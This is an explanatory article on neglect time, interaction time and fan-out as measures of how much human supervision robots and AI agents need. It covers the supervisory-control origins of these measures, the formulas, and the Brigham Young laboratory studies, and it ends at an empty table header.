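# Neglect tolerance and interaction time as measures of AI agent autonomy

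## Why robot researchers measured unattended time

Neglect time and interaction time are measures of how much supervision a machine needs. Neglect time is how long a machine is likely to keep working acceptably unattended. Interaction time is how long a person is likely to spend getting it working properly again. Computer scientists at Brigham Young University developed both measures in the early 2000s for mobile robots, largely to work out how many one person could run at once. People now also leave AI systems to work alone on programming and other tasks, and have to decide how often to check on them.

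### Supervisory control

The two measures are based on an older working arrangement called supervisory control, in which a person sets a goal, a machine works towards it alone for a while, and the person comes back to check on it, correct it or give it a new task. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the name to the way a manager deals with staff. The manager gives general directions, the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary, and the more capable the staff are, the less the manager has to get involved. Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor what it does, intervene if necessary, and learn something for the next plan. They describe the person's part as "intermittent more than continuous". Their simplest case is an elevator operator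 who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that stops the doors from closing automatically.

In the 1960s, engineers planning to use mechanical arms on the Moon and the sea floor had an early reason to want machines that could work unattended. Signals could take seconds to arrive, which made direct control very awkward because the operator saw the result of each movement late. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators fell into a "move-and-wait" habit without being told to, stopping after each movement to see what had happened. Operators need fewer of these pauses when the remote machine can make small decisions for itself. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, adds that such a machine helps even without a delay, since it can react faster than a distant person when it is about to hit something or drop what it holds.

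McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, described the hope that the human would stop being an "operator" and become a "supervisor", who issues complex instructions and hears back only if the machine cannot carry them out. In the simulation, a person used a pair of mechanical fingers on a screen to move a block into a hole, and could leave the fiddly parts (gripping the block, finding the hole, letting go) to short automatic routines. To find out how much attention the routines saved, McCandlish counted the control signals the person sent. The count is crude, and operators tended to want a picture even during the automatic parts, for reassurance. But it already measures the load on the human rather than the machine's skill.

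### Between the joystick and full autonomy

Joystick driving, or teleoperation, is one extreme of robot control. The robot moves while the driver pushes the stick, so someone has to attend to it all the time. Full autonomy is the other extreme, where the robot chooses its own actions without human input. Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson (2003), in *Neglect Tolerant Teaming*, describe two arrangements in between. In point-to-point driving, the operator tells the robot what to do at the next intersection, and the robot drives itself there and makes the turn. In waypoint driving, the operator clicks a series of points on a map, and the robot travels to each in turn and stops at the last. One instruction lasts longer in waypoint driving, so the operator can leave the robot unattended longer.

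More autonomy is not always better for a robot. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001) gave the rule of thumb that the range of tasks a robot can handle shrinks as its autonomy rises. They built an interface through which one person could switch two robots between several modes. In the fully autonomous mode, a robot wandered about and mapped its surroundings without needing anyone to watch it, but the person could not send it anywhere.

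Two of the group's other papers use this to argue for what researchers should measure. In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, Crandall and Goodrich point out that robots described as fully autonomous often need someone to reprogram or re-engineer them, and propose judging a robot's intelligence by its usefulness to a user. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich call robots that do many things with no human intervention "an interesting but ultimately marginal goal". They think people want "effective servants", and that a servant should save its master's attention. They also think the hours an engineer spends reprogramming a robot should count as attention, in which case a robot that runs alone for long stretches may still require more attention than it saves.

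Researchers also wanted measures that would help them improve their designs. A score for the finished job, such as the time a robot took to reach its target, shows how well the human and robot did together but gives little idea of what to change. Measuring how long a person can leave the robot alone and how long they must spend on it is more useful for this, because the first depends mainly on the robot's abilities and the second largely on the interface.

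### Absence as a kind of delay

The 2001 paper introduced the neglect curve, a graph of a robot's expected performance against the time since a person last attended to it. For a joystick-driven robot, the curve starts high and drops almost straight down. For a fully autonomous robot, it starts lower and stays flat. For a robot following waypoints, it stays fairly high until the waypoints run out and then falls. The group sketched these first curves from what it expected, before it had data, but they gave designers the goal of moving the bend in the curve as far to the right as possible.

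Goodrich and colleagues modeled what happens along that curve on communication delay. When an operator turns from robot A to robot B, robot A has to wait for its next command, much as it would if the signal had a long way to travel. The researchers call this wait a voluntary delay and compare it with involuntary delays, which they put at around 45 minutes between Earth and Mars, 5 seconds between Earth and the Moon, and half a second between their own laptop and their robot. The comparison was useful because engineers had spent decades on methods for coping with delay, and methods for longer delays ought to suit robots that people ignore for longer periods.

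Physics sets the communication delay to Mars, so a mission planner knows it in advance but can't shorten it. An operator who is busy with robot B, however, can return to robot A early, at least if something shows that robot A is in trouble.

### A robot in a field of rocks and trees

Olsen and Goodrich explain their terms with an imaginary robot that has to cross a field of rocks and trees to reach a target. The robot takes a compass direction and a distance, drives in a straight line until it has covered the distance or met an obstacle, then stops and waits. One possible route has three straight legs, so the supervisor has to give an instruction at the start and at each of the two turns.

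Performance here means the speed at which the robot approaches its target. The **performance threshold** is the lowest performance the supervisor will accept. **Neglect time** is the expected time from when the supervisor looks away until performance falls below the threshold. On any one leg, performance drops abruptly from full speed to zero, but nobody can predict exactly when, because the robot may drift sideways into a tree or its distance gauge may be off. Averaged over many legs, performance declines smoothly, and neglect time is the point where the average crosses the threshold.

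Neglect time is an average, so on a particular leg the robot may stop long before its neglect time is up. It also depends on the robot, the field and the performance threshold. Placing the rocks closer together shortens the same robot's neglect time, but enlarging the field without changing the density of rocks has no effect. If the supervisor accepts a lower average speed, the same robot has a longer neglect time.

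**Interaction time** is the expected time a person must spend on the robot to bring its performance back up. If a robot has stopped against a tree, the supervisor has to pick it out as the one that needs help, find out where it is and what is blocking it, plan a way round, and turn the plan into a direction and a distance. Olsen and Goodrich treat these as separate parts of the effort and argue that thinking usually takes up more of it than working the controls. Part of that thinking is recovering situation awareness, the supervisor's knowledge of what each machine is doing and what it will do next. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, note that performance can keep falling while the supervisor catches up. The supervisor therefore has to turn back to a robot some time before its performance reaches the threshold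 to keep it from falling below.

Neglect time alone is easy to inflate. Slowing a robot down lets people ignore it for longer, because it takes longer to reach the next tree, but does not make it more capable. Olsen and Goodrich also imagine a robot that reasons for itself from instructions in formal logic. It might run alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the supervisor ends up worse off.

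The early papers use the term **neglect tolerance** loosely. Olsen and Goodrich introduce it as the way a robot's performance declines under neglect, then define it as a time, which their diagram labels neglect time. Crandall and Goodrich apply it to the whole curve of performance under neglect. By 2005 Crandall and colleagues were defining it as a pair, neglect time and interaction time, because both determine how a person can fit the robot in with other work. The pair is the better definition, because a robot that runs for ten minutes and then needs nine minutes of help frees very little of a person's time.

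**Fan-out** is the number of robots one person can run effectively at once. Crandall and colleagues give the example of a robot whose neglect time is long enough for three interactions. The supervisor starts it, attends to three others, and returns when the first needs attention again, for a fan-out of four. In general, fan-out is one plus the ratio of neglect time to interaction time. Attention demand is the fraction of the supervisor's time that one robot takes up, which is a quarter in this example.

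Four robots is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that the robots are identical, that their work does not depend on one another, and that the supervisor is never late. A late supervisor adds wait time, the time a robot spends needing help before anyone attends to it. The task can also limit how many robots are useful. If a field has only two targets, a third robot adds nothing. Olsen and Goodrich also expected each interaction to take longer as the team grew, because the supervisor would have more robots to search through and more to remember about them.

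### The common metrics of 2006

A few years later, *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, 2006) included the measures in a set it proposed for the whole field. Laboratories had been using measures that suited their own applications, so they could not easily compare results. The paper's seven authors came from four universities, NASA, the US Naval Research Laboratory and the US standards institute NIST. They included Goodrich, so the paper is not an independent assessment of the Brigham Young work.

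It lists fan-out among the measures of how well people manage robots. Among the measures of how a human-robot team performs, it lists interaction effort, which is related to interaction time but broader. For autonomy in general it recommends neglect tolerance, meaning only the length of time a robot can be left unattended. It also includes a simpler measure, the ratio of operator time to robot time. If someone spends five minutes entering a route that the robot then follows for an hour, the ratio is 1 to 12.

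Steinfeld and colleagues recommended neglect tolerance only as an overall measure of a robot's autonomy, because it depends at once on the difficulty of the task, the ability of the robot, the interface and the user. They did not consider it a guide to details such as how the robot fails. That limitation may be acceptable for a robot in a field of rocks, but when a machine can do damage while unattended, how it fails matters at least as much as when it fails.

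### AI agents and their turns

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Most current agents are built on a language model and carry out tasks over many steps. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

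An agent works in turns. Each turn starts with a human message and lasts until the agent finishes or asks something, or a person interrupts it. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a software vendor's analysis of coding agents, divides work in much the same way, at the points where a human gives input.

Using an AI agent is a form of supervisory control. Someone types a request, does something else, then comes back to read the result and correct it. The terms from robot research apply with little change. The threshold is the lowest quality of work the person will accept, neglect time is how long the agent is likely to stay above it, and interaction time is the time the person spends reading what the agent did, finding where it went wrong and writing a better instruction.

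The same two times could help decide how long an agent may run between check-ins, but an agent's failures can be harder to see than those of the robot in the field. That robot stops when it meets a rock, and anyone who glances at the screen can see that it has stopped. Olsen and Goodrich had already noticed a harder case, in which a robot drives quickly into a dead end and seems to be doing well while it falls behind. An agent that has misread its instructions can spend a whole turn this way. A log of the turn would show how long the agent worked, but finding its neglect time would also require measuring how good the work was along the way and deciding what quality is too low.

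## The mathematics of neglect, interaction and fan-out

Attention demand and fan-out are easy to calculate from neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT), but NT and IT are harder to obtain. They come from curves of performance against time, and they change whenever the supervisor moves the performance threshold.

### From a curve to a neglect time

Drawing a neglect curve requires scoring the machine's performance from moment to moment. Crandall (2003), in *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems*, divides the work a robot does in a short interval by the most work it could have done. Crandall and colleagues applied this to simulated robots with a top speed of 30 inches per second, and counted as work the distance by which a robot got closer to its goal. A robot that gets 15 inches closer in one second scores 0.5, one that stands still scores 0, and one that moves away scores less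 than 0.

A hypothetical machine scores 0.8 when its supervisor leaves it and loses 0.05 with each minute of neglect. If the supervisor accepts no score below 0.2, the machine's neglect time is 12 minutes, because 0.8 − 12 × 0.05 = 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.5 cuts the neglect time to 6 minutes.

Two machines with the same neglect time can do very different amounts of work in that time, so Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, also calculate average performance during neglect. This is the area under the neglect curve from zero to NT, divided by NT. With a threshold of 0.2, the average for the invented machine is 0.5. A machine whose performance held at 0.8 for 12 minutes and then dropped immediately to zero would have the same neglect time but an average of 0.8.

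The curve is an average over many runs, which can mislead a supervisor whose machine fails suddenly. Suppose a machine works at 0.8 until it breaks down completely, and has the same chance of breaking down in each minute it is still running. Its average performance falls to 0.2 when three quarters of the runs have failed. If that takes 12 minutes, the neglect time is 12 minutes, but a supervisor who wanted to be 90% sure of finding the machine still running would have to come back in less than one. Crandall and colleagues mention 90% confidence that the robot will not fail as another possible basis for the threshold, and leave it to future work. That basis is probably better for a machine that can do damage when it fails.

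### Recovery, switching and difficulty

Interaction has its own curve, which plots expected performance against the time since the supervisor turned to the machine. The Brigham Young group calls it interface efficiency. The curve is steep if the interface lets the supervisor quickly see what is wrong and correct it. Its shape also depends on how long the machine was left alone beforehand.

Crandall models the neglect curve by assuming that every interaction returns the machine to peak performance, so each period of neglect starts from the same level however badly the last one ended. This is reasonable if a robot took a wrong turn, but not if it broke something, because the damage can carry over into the next period.

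The switching cost is the time the supervisor needs to catch up with the machine, during which performance may still be falling. If it is a minute, the supervisor of the invented machine has to turn back to it after 11 minutes to keep performance from dropping below 0.2. Crandall and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether that minute is part of neglect time. Their formal definition ends neglect time when performance reaches the threshold, but their explanation of the diagram ends it when performance starts to rise again. The minute should count as interaction time, since the supervisor cannot use it for anything else.

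Both curves also depend on how difficult the surroundings are, so a machine has a different pair of curves for each level of difficulty. Goodrich and colleagues put a number on this for robots in mazes:

complexity = (weight × clutter) + (weight × branching)

Clutter and branching both run from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated clutter from how fast the robot's sonar readings changed, how often it changed direction and how much its speed varied. They estimated branching from the number of directions open to the robot. They argued that the estimate could be rough, because complexity can be defined as whatever makes performance decline. That definition is close to circular, so the number is useful only for the kind of task on which someone has tried it. Crandall adds that the same surroundings can be simple for one robot and complex for another. Applying a neglect time to a different kind of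 work, such as programming, first requires a new measure of difficulty.

### Attention demand and fan-out

A full cycle consists of one period of neglect and one interaction, so it lasts NT + IT. The supervisor is busy with the machine for IT of it. From this, Olsen and Goodrich get three measures:

attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

free time = 1 − attention demand

fan-out = 1 / attention demand = NT / IT + 1

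With a neglect time of 12 minutes and an interaction time of 4 minutes, attention demand is 4/16, or 0.25. The supervisor is free three quarters of the time, which is enough to run three more machines of the same kind, for a fan-out of 4. A joystick-driven robot stops about half a second after the driver lets go, so its attention demand is almost 1 and its fan-out is barely above 1.

Small errors in dividing time between neglect and interaction can change fan-out substantially. If a supervisor comes back after 11 minutes and spends 4 on the machine, fan-out is 3.75, which in practice means three machines. If the first of those 4 minutes, spent switching, is counted as neglect, the times for the same work become 12 and 3 and fan-out becomes 5.

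Interaction time is the harder of the two to observe, because much of it is thinking. Olsen and Goodrich therefore also run the formulas backwards, to get interaction time from quantities they can measure:

IT = NT / (fan-out − 1)

IT = NT × (1 − free time) / free time

Both give 4 minutes for the example. In practice, researchers have to estimate free time from how well people do a second task, such as mental arithmetic, while running the robot. Olsen and Goodrich call the result interaction effort instead of interaction time, and use it only to compare interfaces.

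The threshold affects fan-out as well as neglect time. To plan a team, Crandall and colleagues add up the average performance of all the robots and look for the thresholds that give the highest total without overloading the supervisor. With a threshold of 0.2, the invented machine has a fan-out of 4. If it recovers at a steady rate, its average over the whole cycle is 0.5, so four machines give a total of 2. With a threshold of 0.5, neglect time is 6 minutes, and interaction time might be 3 minutes because the supervisor has less to correct. Fan-out is then 3, the average is 0.65, and the total is 1.95.

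The fourth machine therefore adds almost nothing, and the supervisor has to accept worse work from the other three to make room for it. Adding up the scores also treats two half-good results as equal to one good one. That may be fair when measuring the ground a search team covers, but not when judging programs, because two that half work are not worth one that works.

### The parts of an interaction

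The formula for fan-out treats interaction time as fixed. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide it into four components:

- monitoring and selection, in which the supervisor reviews all the robots and decides which one to help next
- context switching, in which the supervisor recalls what that robot was doing and what trouble it is in
- problem solving, in which the supervisor plans what it should do
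- command expression, in which the supervisor gives the instruction through the controls.

Ordinary desktop software mostly involves only problem solving and command expression. Monitoring and context switching come from managing several machines, so these are the parts likely to grow as machines are added.

Designers can shorten monitoring and selection, but Olsen and Goodrich point out that each method has drawbacks. The interface can present the robots in a fixed order, which takes no effort from the supervisor but may leave the robot in most trouble until last. Letting the supervisor choose produces better choices but takes more time. The interface can also rank the robots by how much they seem to need help, but a ranking based on lack of progress would keep bringing up a robot with a broken wheel when the supervisor might do better to abandon it. Automatic selection may also lengthen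 context switching, because the supervisor does not know why the interface selected that robot.

Crandall and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method can estimate fan-out from experiments with a single robot, but the estimate will be too high if interaction time grows with the team. Suppose that neglect time is 12 minutes and that each interaction takes 2 minutes plus half a minute for every machine in the team. With one machine, interaction time is 2.5 minutes and the formula gives a fan-out of 5.8. With five machines, each interaction takes 4.5 minutes and fan-out falls to 3.7, so one supervisor could not manage all five. The largest team that works is four machines, with interactions of 4 minutes.

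### Activity time and overlap

Olsen and Wood use a different formula:

fan-out = AT / IT

Here AT is **activity time**, the time a robot makes progress after a command, whether or not anyone is watching. A supervisor who does not trust a robot's distance gauge may watch the robot until its next turn. That time counts towards activity time but not neglect time. Activity time is easier to record than neglect time because it can be measured without knowing where the supervisor was looking.

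The two times are related by the overlap, O, which is the share of interaction time in which the robot is also active:

AT = O × IT + NT

A car moves almost the whole time someone is steering it, so its overlap is about 1. Its neglect time is tiny, which makes its activity time about equal to its interaction time and its fan-out about 1. A factory robot stands idle while someone sets it up, so its overlap is 0. It can then run for days or months after one day of setup, so its fan-out is very high.

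Substituting the second formula into the first gives fan-out = NT / IT + O. This equals Olsen and Goodrich's formula when the overlap is 1 and is one machine lower when the overlap is 0. With a neglect time of 12 minutes and an interaction time of 4 minutes, fan-out is 4 if each machine keeps working while the supervisor deals with it and 3 if it stops.

The gap arises because one formula counts the machines a supervisor can look after and the other counts only those active at any moment. A supervisor with four machines that each stop during an interaction can look after all four, but one is always stopped, so only three are active. This difference of one machine matters a great deal to someone running two machines but hardly at all to someone running thirty.

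AI agents can have either kind of overlap. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available. An agent with a question can carry on with steps that do not depend on the answer, even while the person is answering. While it has such steps left, its overlap is 1. Once they run out, it can only search existing records for the answer or wait.

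### Teams of unlike machines

With identical machines, one division shows how many a supervisor can run. With unlike machines, the supervisor needs to know whether a particular team is feasible. Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, required the attention demands of the team to add up to no more than 1. In 2005 Crandall and colleagues gave a stricter test, in which each machine's neglect time has to be long enough for the supervisor to see to all the others. For identical machines, both tests reduce to the formula for fan-out. For unlike machines they can disagree, as they do for these three (times in minutes):

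| Machine | NT | IT | Attention demand | Time needed for the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | 0.25 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 0.25 | 7 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 0.23 | 6 |

The team passes the 2003 test because its attention demands add up to about 0.73, which seems to leave the supervisor more than a quarter of the time to spare. But it fails the 2005 test because machine B can run unattended for only 6 minutes, and the supervisor needs 7 to deal with A and C.

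The 2003 test is too lenient because it ignores when the work must be done. For example, one machine might need half a minute of help after every 2 minutes alone, and another might need 10 minutes of help after every hour. Together they take up only about a third of the supervisor's time, but the supervisor cannot run both without letting the first one fail, unless the supervisor can interrupt the ten-minute job.

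But the 2005 test can be too strict, because it assumes one visit to each machine per round. If the supervisor repeats the order A, B, C, B, then A is unattended for 7 minutes, B for at most 4 and C for 8, all within their neglect times. With the extra visit to B, the supervisor is busy for 11 minutes out of every 13, or about 85% of the time instead of 73%, even when taking the longest breaks the neglect times allow.

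In *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, Mau (2007) used mathematical analysis and simulation to study teams whose robots differ or whose neglect or interaction times vary. The largest possible team was at least as big as the fan-out formula predicts. Mau concludes that in practice the formula gives a lower bound on the maximum team size, although earlier papers had presented it as an upper bound. The result depends on having a good schedule, which a person who decides from moment to moment which robot to help may not find.

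### Longer neglect times that save no attention

The formulas put numbers on two cases from the early papers, the slowed-down robot and the robot that needs elaborate instructions.

Take a robot with neglect and interaction times of 12 and 4 minutes, and halve its speed. It now takes 24 minutes to reach the next tree, so its fan-out rises from 4 to 7. But seven robots at half speed do only as much as three and a half at full speed, which is less than the original four did. That assumes the robots keep moving while the supervisor helps them. If they stop, six half-speed robots are moving at any moment where three full-speed ones were before, and the amount of work is the same. Either way, the supervisor has three more robots to look after and gets no more done. (Olsen and Wood later varied robot speed in an experiment, and activity time and fan-out fell as speed rose.)

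A performance score can hide this. If the score compares a robot's progress with its own top speed, a slow robot gets full marks for progressing as fast as it can. Crandall allows for scoring a robot against the capacity of something else. Scoring both robots against the faster one's top speed would show the difference. But Olsen and Goodrich note that driving slowly might be very effective if the task is to study the rocks and trees along the way.

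Elaborate instructions reduce fan-out by increasing interaction time. Suppose a more capable robot can run alone for 36 minutes instead of 12, but the supervisor needs 18 minutes instead of 4 to write its instructions. Attention demand rises from a quarter to a third, and fan-out falls from 4 to 3. In general, a longer neglect time raises fan-out only if interaction time grows by a smaller proportion.

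In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) describe this as a general hazard of adding autonomy: people can neglect the robot for longer, but it may perform less well and need longer interactions. Someone who spends an hour writing a detailed specification so that an AI agent can work alone for two hours has a fan-out of 3, and time spent checking the result would lower it.

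### The robot in the dead end

A neglect curve shows how well a machine seems to be doing at each moment, which can differ from how well the job is going. Olsen and Goodrich call these current and overall effectiveness. Suppose their robot drives for five minutes into a dead end. Its current effectiveness is excellent during that time, but it then has to back out, and after ten minutes it is where it started. A supervisor who looks at the score after four minutes has good reason to leave the robot alone, and a neglect time based on that score will include minutes the robot spent making things worse.

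In their simulated mazes, Crandall and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the robot's distance from its goal along the shortest open route, not in a straight line. On that measure, a robot entering a dead end scores negative at once because it is moving away from its goal. The researchers could do this because they had a complete map of the maze. A supervisor sending a robot into an unexplored building has no such map, and neither does someone asking an AI agent to diagnose a fault that nobody understands yet. In those cases, overall effectiveness is known only at the end.

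### What the formulas assume

Crandall assumes that someone can measure or estimate performance continuously, but concedes that it is often easy to judge a finished task and hard to judge one in progress. Without continuous measurements or estimates, no one can plot a neglect curve or find where it crosses a threshold.

The environment also has to be stable. Crandall and colleagues treat the average over one cycle of neglect and interaction as the average over all time, which is correct only if later cycles resemble the first. A robot that moves from an open field into a wood needs new values for neglect time and interaction time.

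The machines have to be independent, by which Crandall and colleagues mean that no robot can do another's job and none depends on another's performance. Even robots with separate goals share the supervisor, who neglects one while attending to the other. Goodrich and colleagues show how this can go wrong when robots choose for themselves how much help to ask for. In their simplified version, each of two robots can try to take a short passage, which stands for asking for the supervisor's full attention. If only one tries it, that robot reaches its goal in 7 moves and the other needs 19. If both try it, they need 16 each, and if neither does, 11 each. Whatever one robot does, the other gets there sooner by trying the short passage. Two robots programmed to minimize their own travel time will therefore both try it and take 16 moves each instead of 11. This is an example of the prisoner's dilemma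 from game theory.

Finally, the supervisor has to arrive on time, which is hardest at the maximum fan-out. A supervisor with four machines that each run for 12 minutes and take 4 minutes to fix is busy for all 16 minutes of every cycle. This leaves no time to catch up, so one late visit makes the next ones late too. Crandall and Cummings compare the basic formula with a later version that gives a lower fan-out because it adds wait time to interaction time.

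## Laboratory measurements of neglect and interaction

Someone looking after one robot has no reason to neglect it, so researchers measuring neglect have to give that person another task. The Brigham Young group mostly used mental arithmetic. Olsen and Goodrich suggest other tasks that take up attention, such as reading email, classifying objects or holding a made-up phone conversation.

### Arithmetic at the joystick

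In Crandall's first experiment, four people drove a real robot around one floor of a university building with a joystick in the right hand and answered two-digit arithmetic problems with a mouse in the left. Each person drove the robot under direct control, where it went wherever the joystick pointed, and under shared control, where it also used its sonar to steer away from obstacles. The drivers decided when to call up a new problem and then had five seconds to answer it.

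With direct control, drivers spent 38% of their time on arithmetic, and the robot averaged 63% of the best possible speed. With shared control, in which the robot could avoid obstacles, the figures rose to 57% and 85%. Shared control therefore left people more time for other work and also got the robot around the building faster. But the experiment could not measure neglect time, because the drivers looked away only when they chose to. Plotting a neglect curve requires absences of known length, including some that a sensible supervisor would not choose.

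### Forty students and two robots

In their main study, Crandall and colleagues had the computer set the length of each period of neglect. Forty computer science and engineering students who had never driven the robots guided simulated ones to goals in a set of mazes. Each student did three ten-minute sessions and learned two of the three ways of driving. Of the 120 sessions, 15 used a joystick, 48 used point-to-point commands (such as "turn left at the next intersection") and 57 used waypoints.

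Each student had two robots. After finishing with one, the student clicked a button, and the computer kept the student from returning to that robot for a random time, between 5 and 30 seconds for point-to-point driving and between 10 and 60 seconds for waypoints. Meanwhile, the student attended to the other robot, or did arithmetic if both were off limits. In joystick sessions, the student drove one robot for about ten seconds, did one arithmetic problem, and then drove whichever robot the computer chose next.

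Throughout each session, the computer scored how fast each robot was approaching its goal. The researchers averaged these scores by the time since a student had left the robot to get the neglect curve, and by the time since a student had returned to it to get the recovery curve. Crandall and Goodrich explain that each interaction lasted as long as the student thought necessary, so the interaction time for a given absence is the average time students spent on a robot after being away that long.

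In mazes of medium difficulty, a waypoint robot was still working at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while the other robots were at or near zero. A joystick-driven robot scored zero because it stood still. A point-to-point robot that had carried out its last command also scored zero, because it kept driving straight ahead and on average got no closer to its goal. Despite the equal scores, a robot that drives aimlessly is more likely to do damage than one that has stopped.

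A point-to-point robot stayed useful alone for less time in harder mazes. In an easy maze, its average score fell from 0.6 to 0.15 in 30 seconds. In a hard one, it started at 0.42 and fell almost to zero in about 12 seconds. Waypoint robots were still making some progress after 60 seconds at every level of difficulty, but the experiment did not test longer absences, so how long they could have continued is unknown.

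### How long recovery took

Joystick-driven robots recovered fastest, reaching nearly their best performance within a few seconds of the driver's return, while the other two kinds took more than ten seconds. After four or five seconds of attention, a point-to-point robot did about equally well whether its student had been away for 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Crandall infers that the students got what they needed from the screen rather than from memory. This suggests the interface worked well, but people forget little in 30 seconds, and someone who comes back after an hour may need far longer to catch up.

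Waypoint robots needed longer interactions after longer absences. A student who returned after 20 or 40 seconds often just checked that the robot was on its way and left again. After 60 seconds, the robot was more likely to have reached its goal and to need a whole new route. With point-to-point driving, interactions took longer in harder mazes because the robots often failed to carry out their commands and the students watched them more closely.

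A waypoint robot's score also kept rising for a few seconds after the student left, because the robot first had to turn towards the next waypoint and students trusted it enough to leave before it set off. This is a problem for the definition of interaction time, since part of the recovery happened after the student had gone.

The curves also showed that, in an easy maze, a point-to-point robot's average performance rose until the student was spending about half the time on it, and that more attention made it perform worse. Cutting the student's share of time from 50% to 30% reduced performance only slightly and, by the formula for fan-out, would allow three robots instead of two. A designer could not have found this tradeoff from a neglect time measured at a single threshold.

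Studies with 40 people are expensive, so Crandall tried estimating the curves again with only three students for each way of driving. The new curves were usually within 0.2 of the originals and ranked the designs in the same order. But an error of 0.2 is too large for deciding when an operator should return to a machine. If a machine's performance falls by 0.05 a minute and its neglect time is 12 minutes, that error could put the estimate anywhere from 8 to 16 minutes.

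### A condemned building

The simulated robots always had their exact position. Crandall and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot with a camera, a laser range finder and sonar, in a condemned building where they had set out boxes to make it more like a maze. Eight students who had driven the robot before took part, and played Tetris when they were not attending to it. The study compared point-to-point commands with waypoints in both a simple and a more complex layout.

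In the simulator, waypoints had been better in nearly every respect. In the building, the robot reached higher performance with point-to-point commands, but its performance also fell much faster once the student looked away. The researchers attributed the difference largely to errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. A student could click the right spot on the map and the robot would drive to the wrong place. These errors had less effect on a command to turn left at the next intersection, which does not depend on the map.

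The choice between the two designs therefore depended on whether the supervisor wanted better work or more free time. The comparison with the simulator is imperfect because the people, their experience and the secondary task also differed. Even so, it shows that a fault too small to stop a robot can still spoil the work it does alone. Crandall and colleagues caution that their measurements apply only to people with the same skills as those they tested. They later used the same method to predict how teams of three robots would perform.

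### Races with eighteen robots

Olsen and Wood estimated fan-out by giving people more robots than they could handle, counting the active robots at regular intervals, and taking the average. This requires only one team size. The more obvious method, adding robots one at a time until the team stops getting better results, requires many trials at each team size, and a realistic task can last from 20 minutes to several hours. Olsen and Wood's method gives only an estimate, because the extra robots are a distraction.

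The task was to search a simulated maze until a robot had touched every target. The supervisor dragged a marker to show each robot where to go, and the screen hid any area that no robot had visited. There were three types of robot, all with the same controls. A simple robot drove straight towards its marker and stopped at the first obstacle. A bouncing robot slid past small obstacles but got stuck in dead ends. A planning robot could sense a short distance around itself and find its way out of small dead ends.

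In early trials, some of the paid volunteers didn't really try, and video recordings showed that they could have managed more robots than they did. All the robots also started in one corner, where they got in each other's way. Olsen and Wood spread the robots around the edge of the maze and turned the trials into races, with groups of eight people competing in one room for cash prizes. After these changes, fan-out increased and results varied less from person to person.

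In the first competition, each of the eight people ran eight races with 18 robots and 10 targets, and obstacles covered 35% of the maze. In a second competition, obstacles covered 22%. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out and activity time, which is how long a robot makes progress after a command, and divided activity time by fan-out to get **interaction effort**. Interaction effort should equal interaction time if their formula is right, but they did not think their measurements were exact enough to call it a time.

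| Obstacles | Robot | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Simple | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| 35% | Bouncing | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| 35% | Planning | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Simple | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| 22% | Bouncing | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| 22% | Planning | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

In the first competition, planning robots stayed active more than three times as long after each command as simple ones, and people kept about three and a half times as many of them active. Interaction effort hardly changed, as the formula predicts, because the controls were the same for every robot and should have taken the same time to use. With fewer obstacles, every type of robot had a longer activity time and a higher fan-out, and the differences in effort were again not statistically significant.

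### What interaction effort measures

The test is less direct than it looks, because fan-out and activity time both come from the same total. Call the combined active time of all the robots A, the length of the race T and the number of commands N. Then:

fan-out = A / T

activity time = A / N

interaction effort = activity time / fan-out = T / N

Interaction effort is just the average time between commands. The fan-out formula would hold in any race if interaction time were defined the same way. In the competitions, people gave commands at about the same rate whichever robots they had, a result that does not follow from arithmetic alone.

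The time between commands is a fair measure of interaction time only if the supervisor is always busy with the task. A supervisor who daydreams between commands gets a higher effort score with the same interface. This is one reason the prizes mattered. It would also make the score hard to interpret for people at work, who have other things to do.

Equal effort could also come from two changes that cancel out. A supervisor with five planning robots has more robots to monitor than a supervisor with one or two simple robots, but fewer problems to solve for each. If the extra monitoring took about as much time as the planning robots saved, total effort would stay about the same.

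### Smaller screens and faster robots

For the third competition, Olsen and Wood used the same robots and maze settings as in the first but cut the screen resolution from 1600 × 1200 to 800 × 600, so people had to scroll to see the whole maze. Interaction effort rose by 46% for simple robots, 25% for bouncing robots and 26% for planning robots. This is the best evidence that interaction effort is a useful measure, because it rose when only the interface had been made worse.

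The experiment also showed where the formula fails. Effort should still have been equal for all three types of robot, but it was 4.48 for simple robots and about 3.5 for the others. Fan-out for the simple robots had dropped to 1.12, so people were working with little more than one robot at a time. Olsen and Wood observed that they spent most of their time entering commands and did very little planning.

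The fourth competition varied the robots' speed but not their intelligence or controls. The last column below is fan-out multiplied by speed, a rough measure of how much ground the whole team covered.

| Robot | Speed | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort | Fan-out × speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
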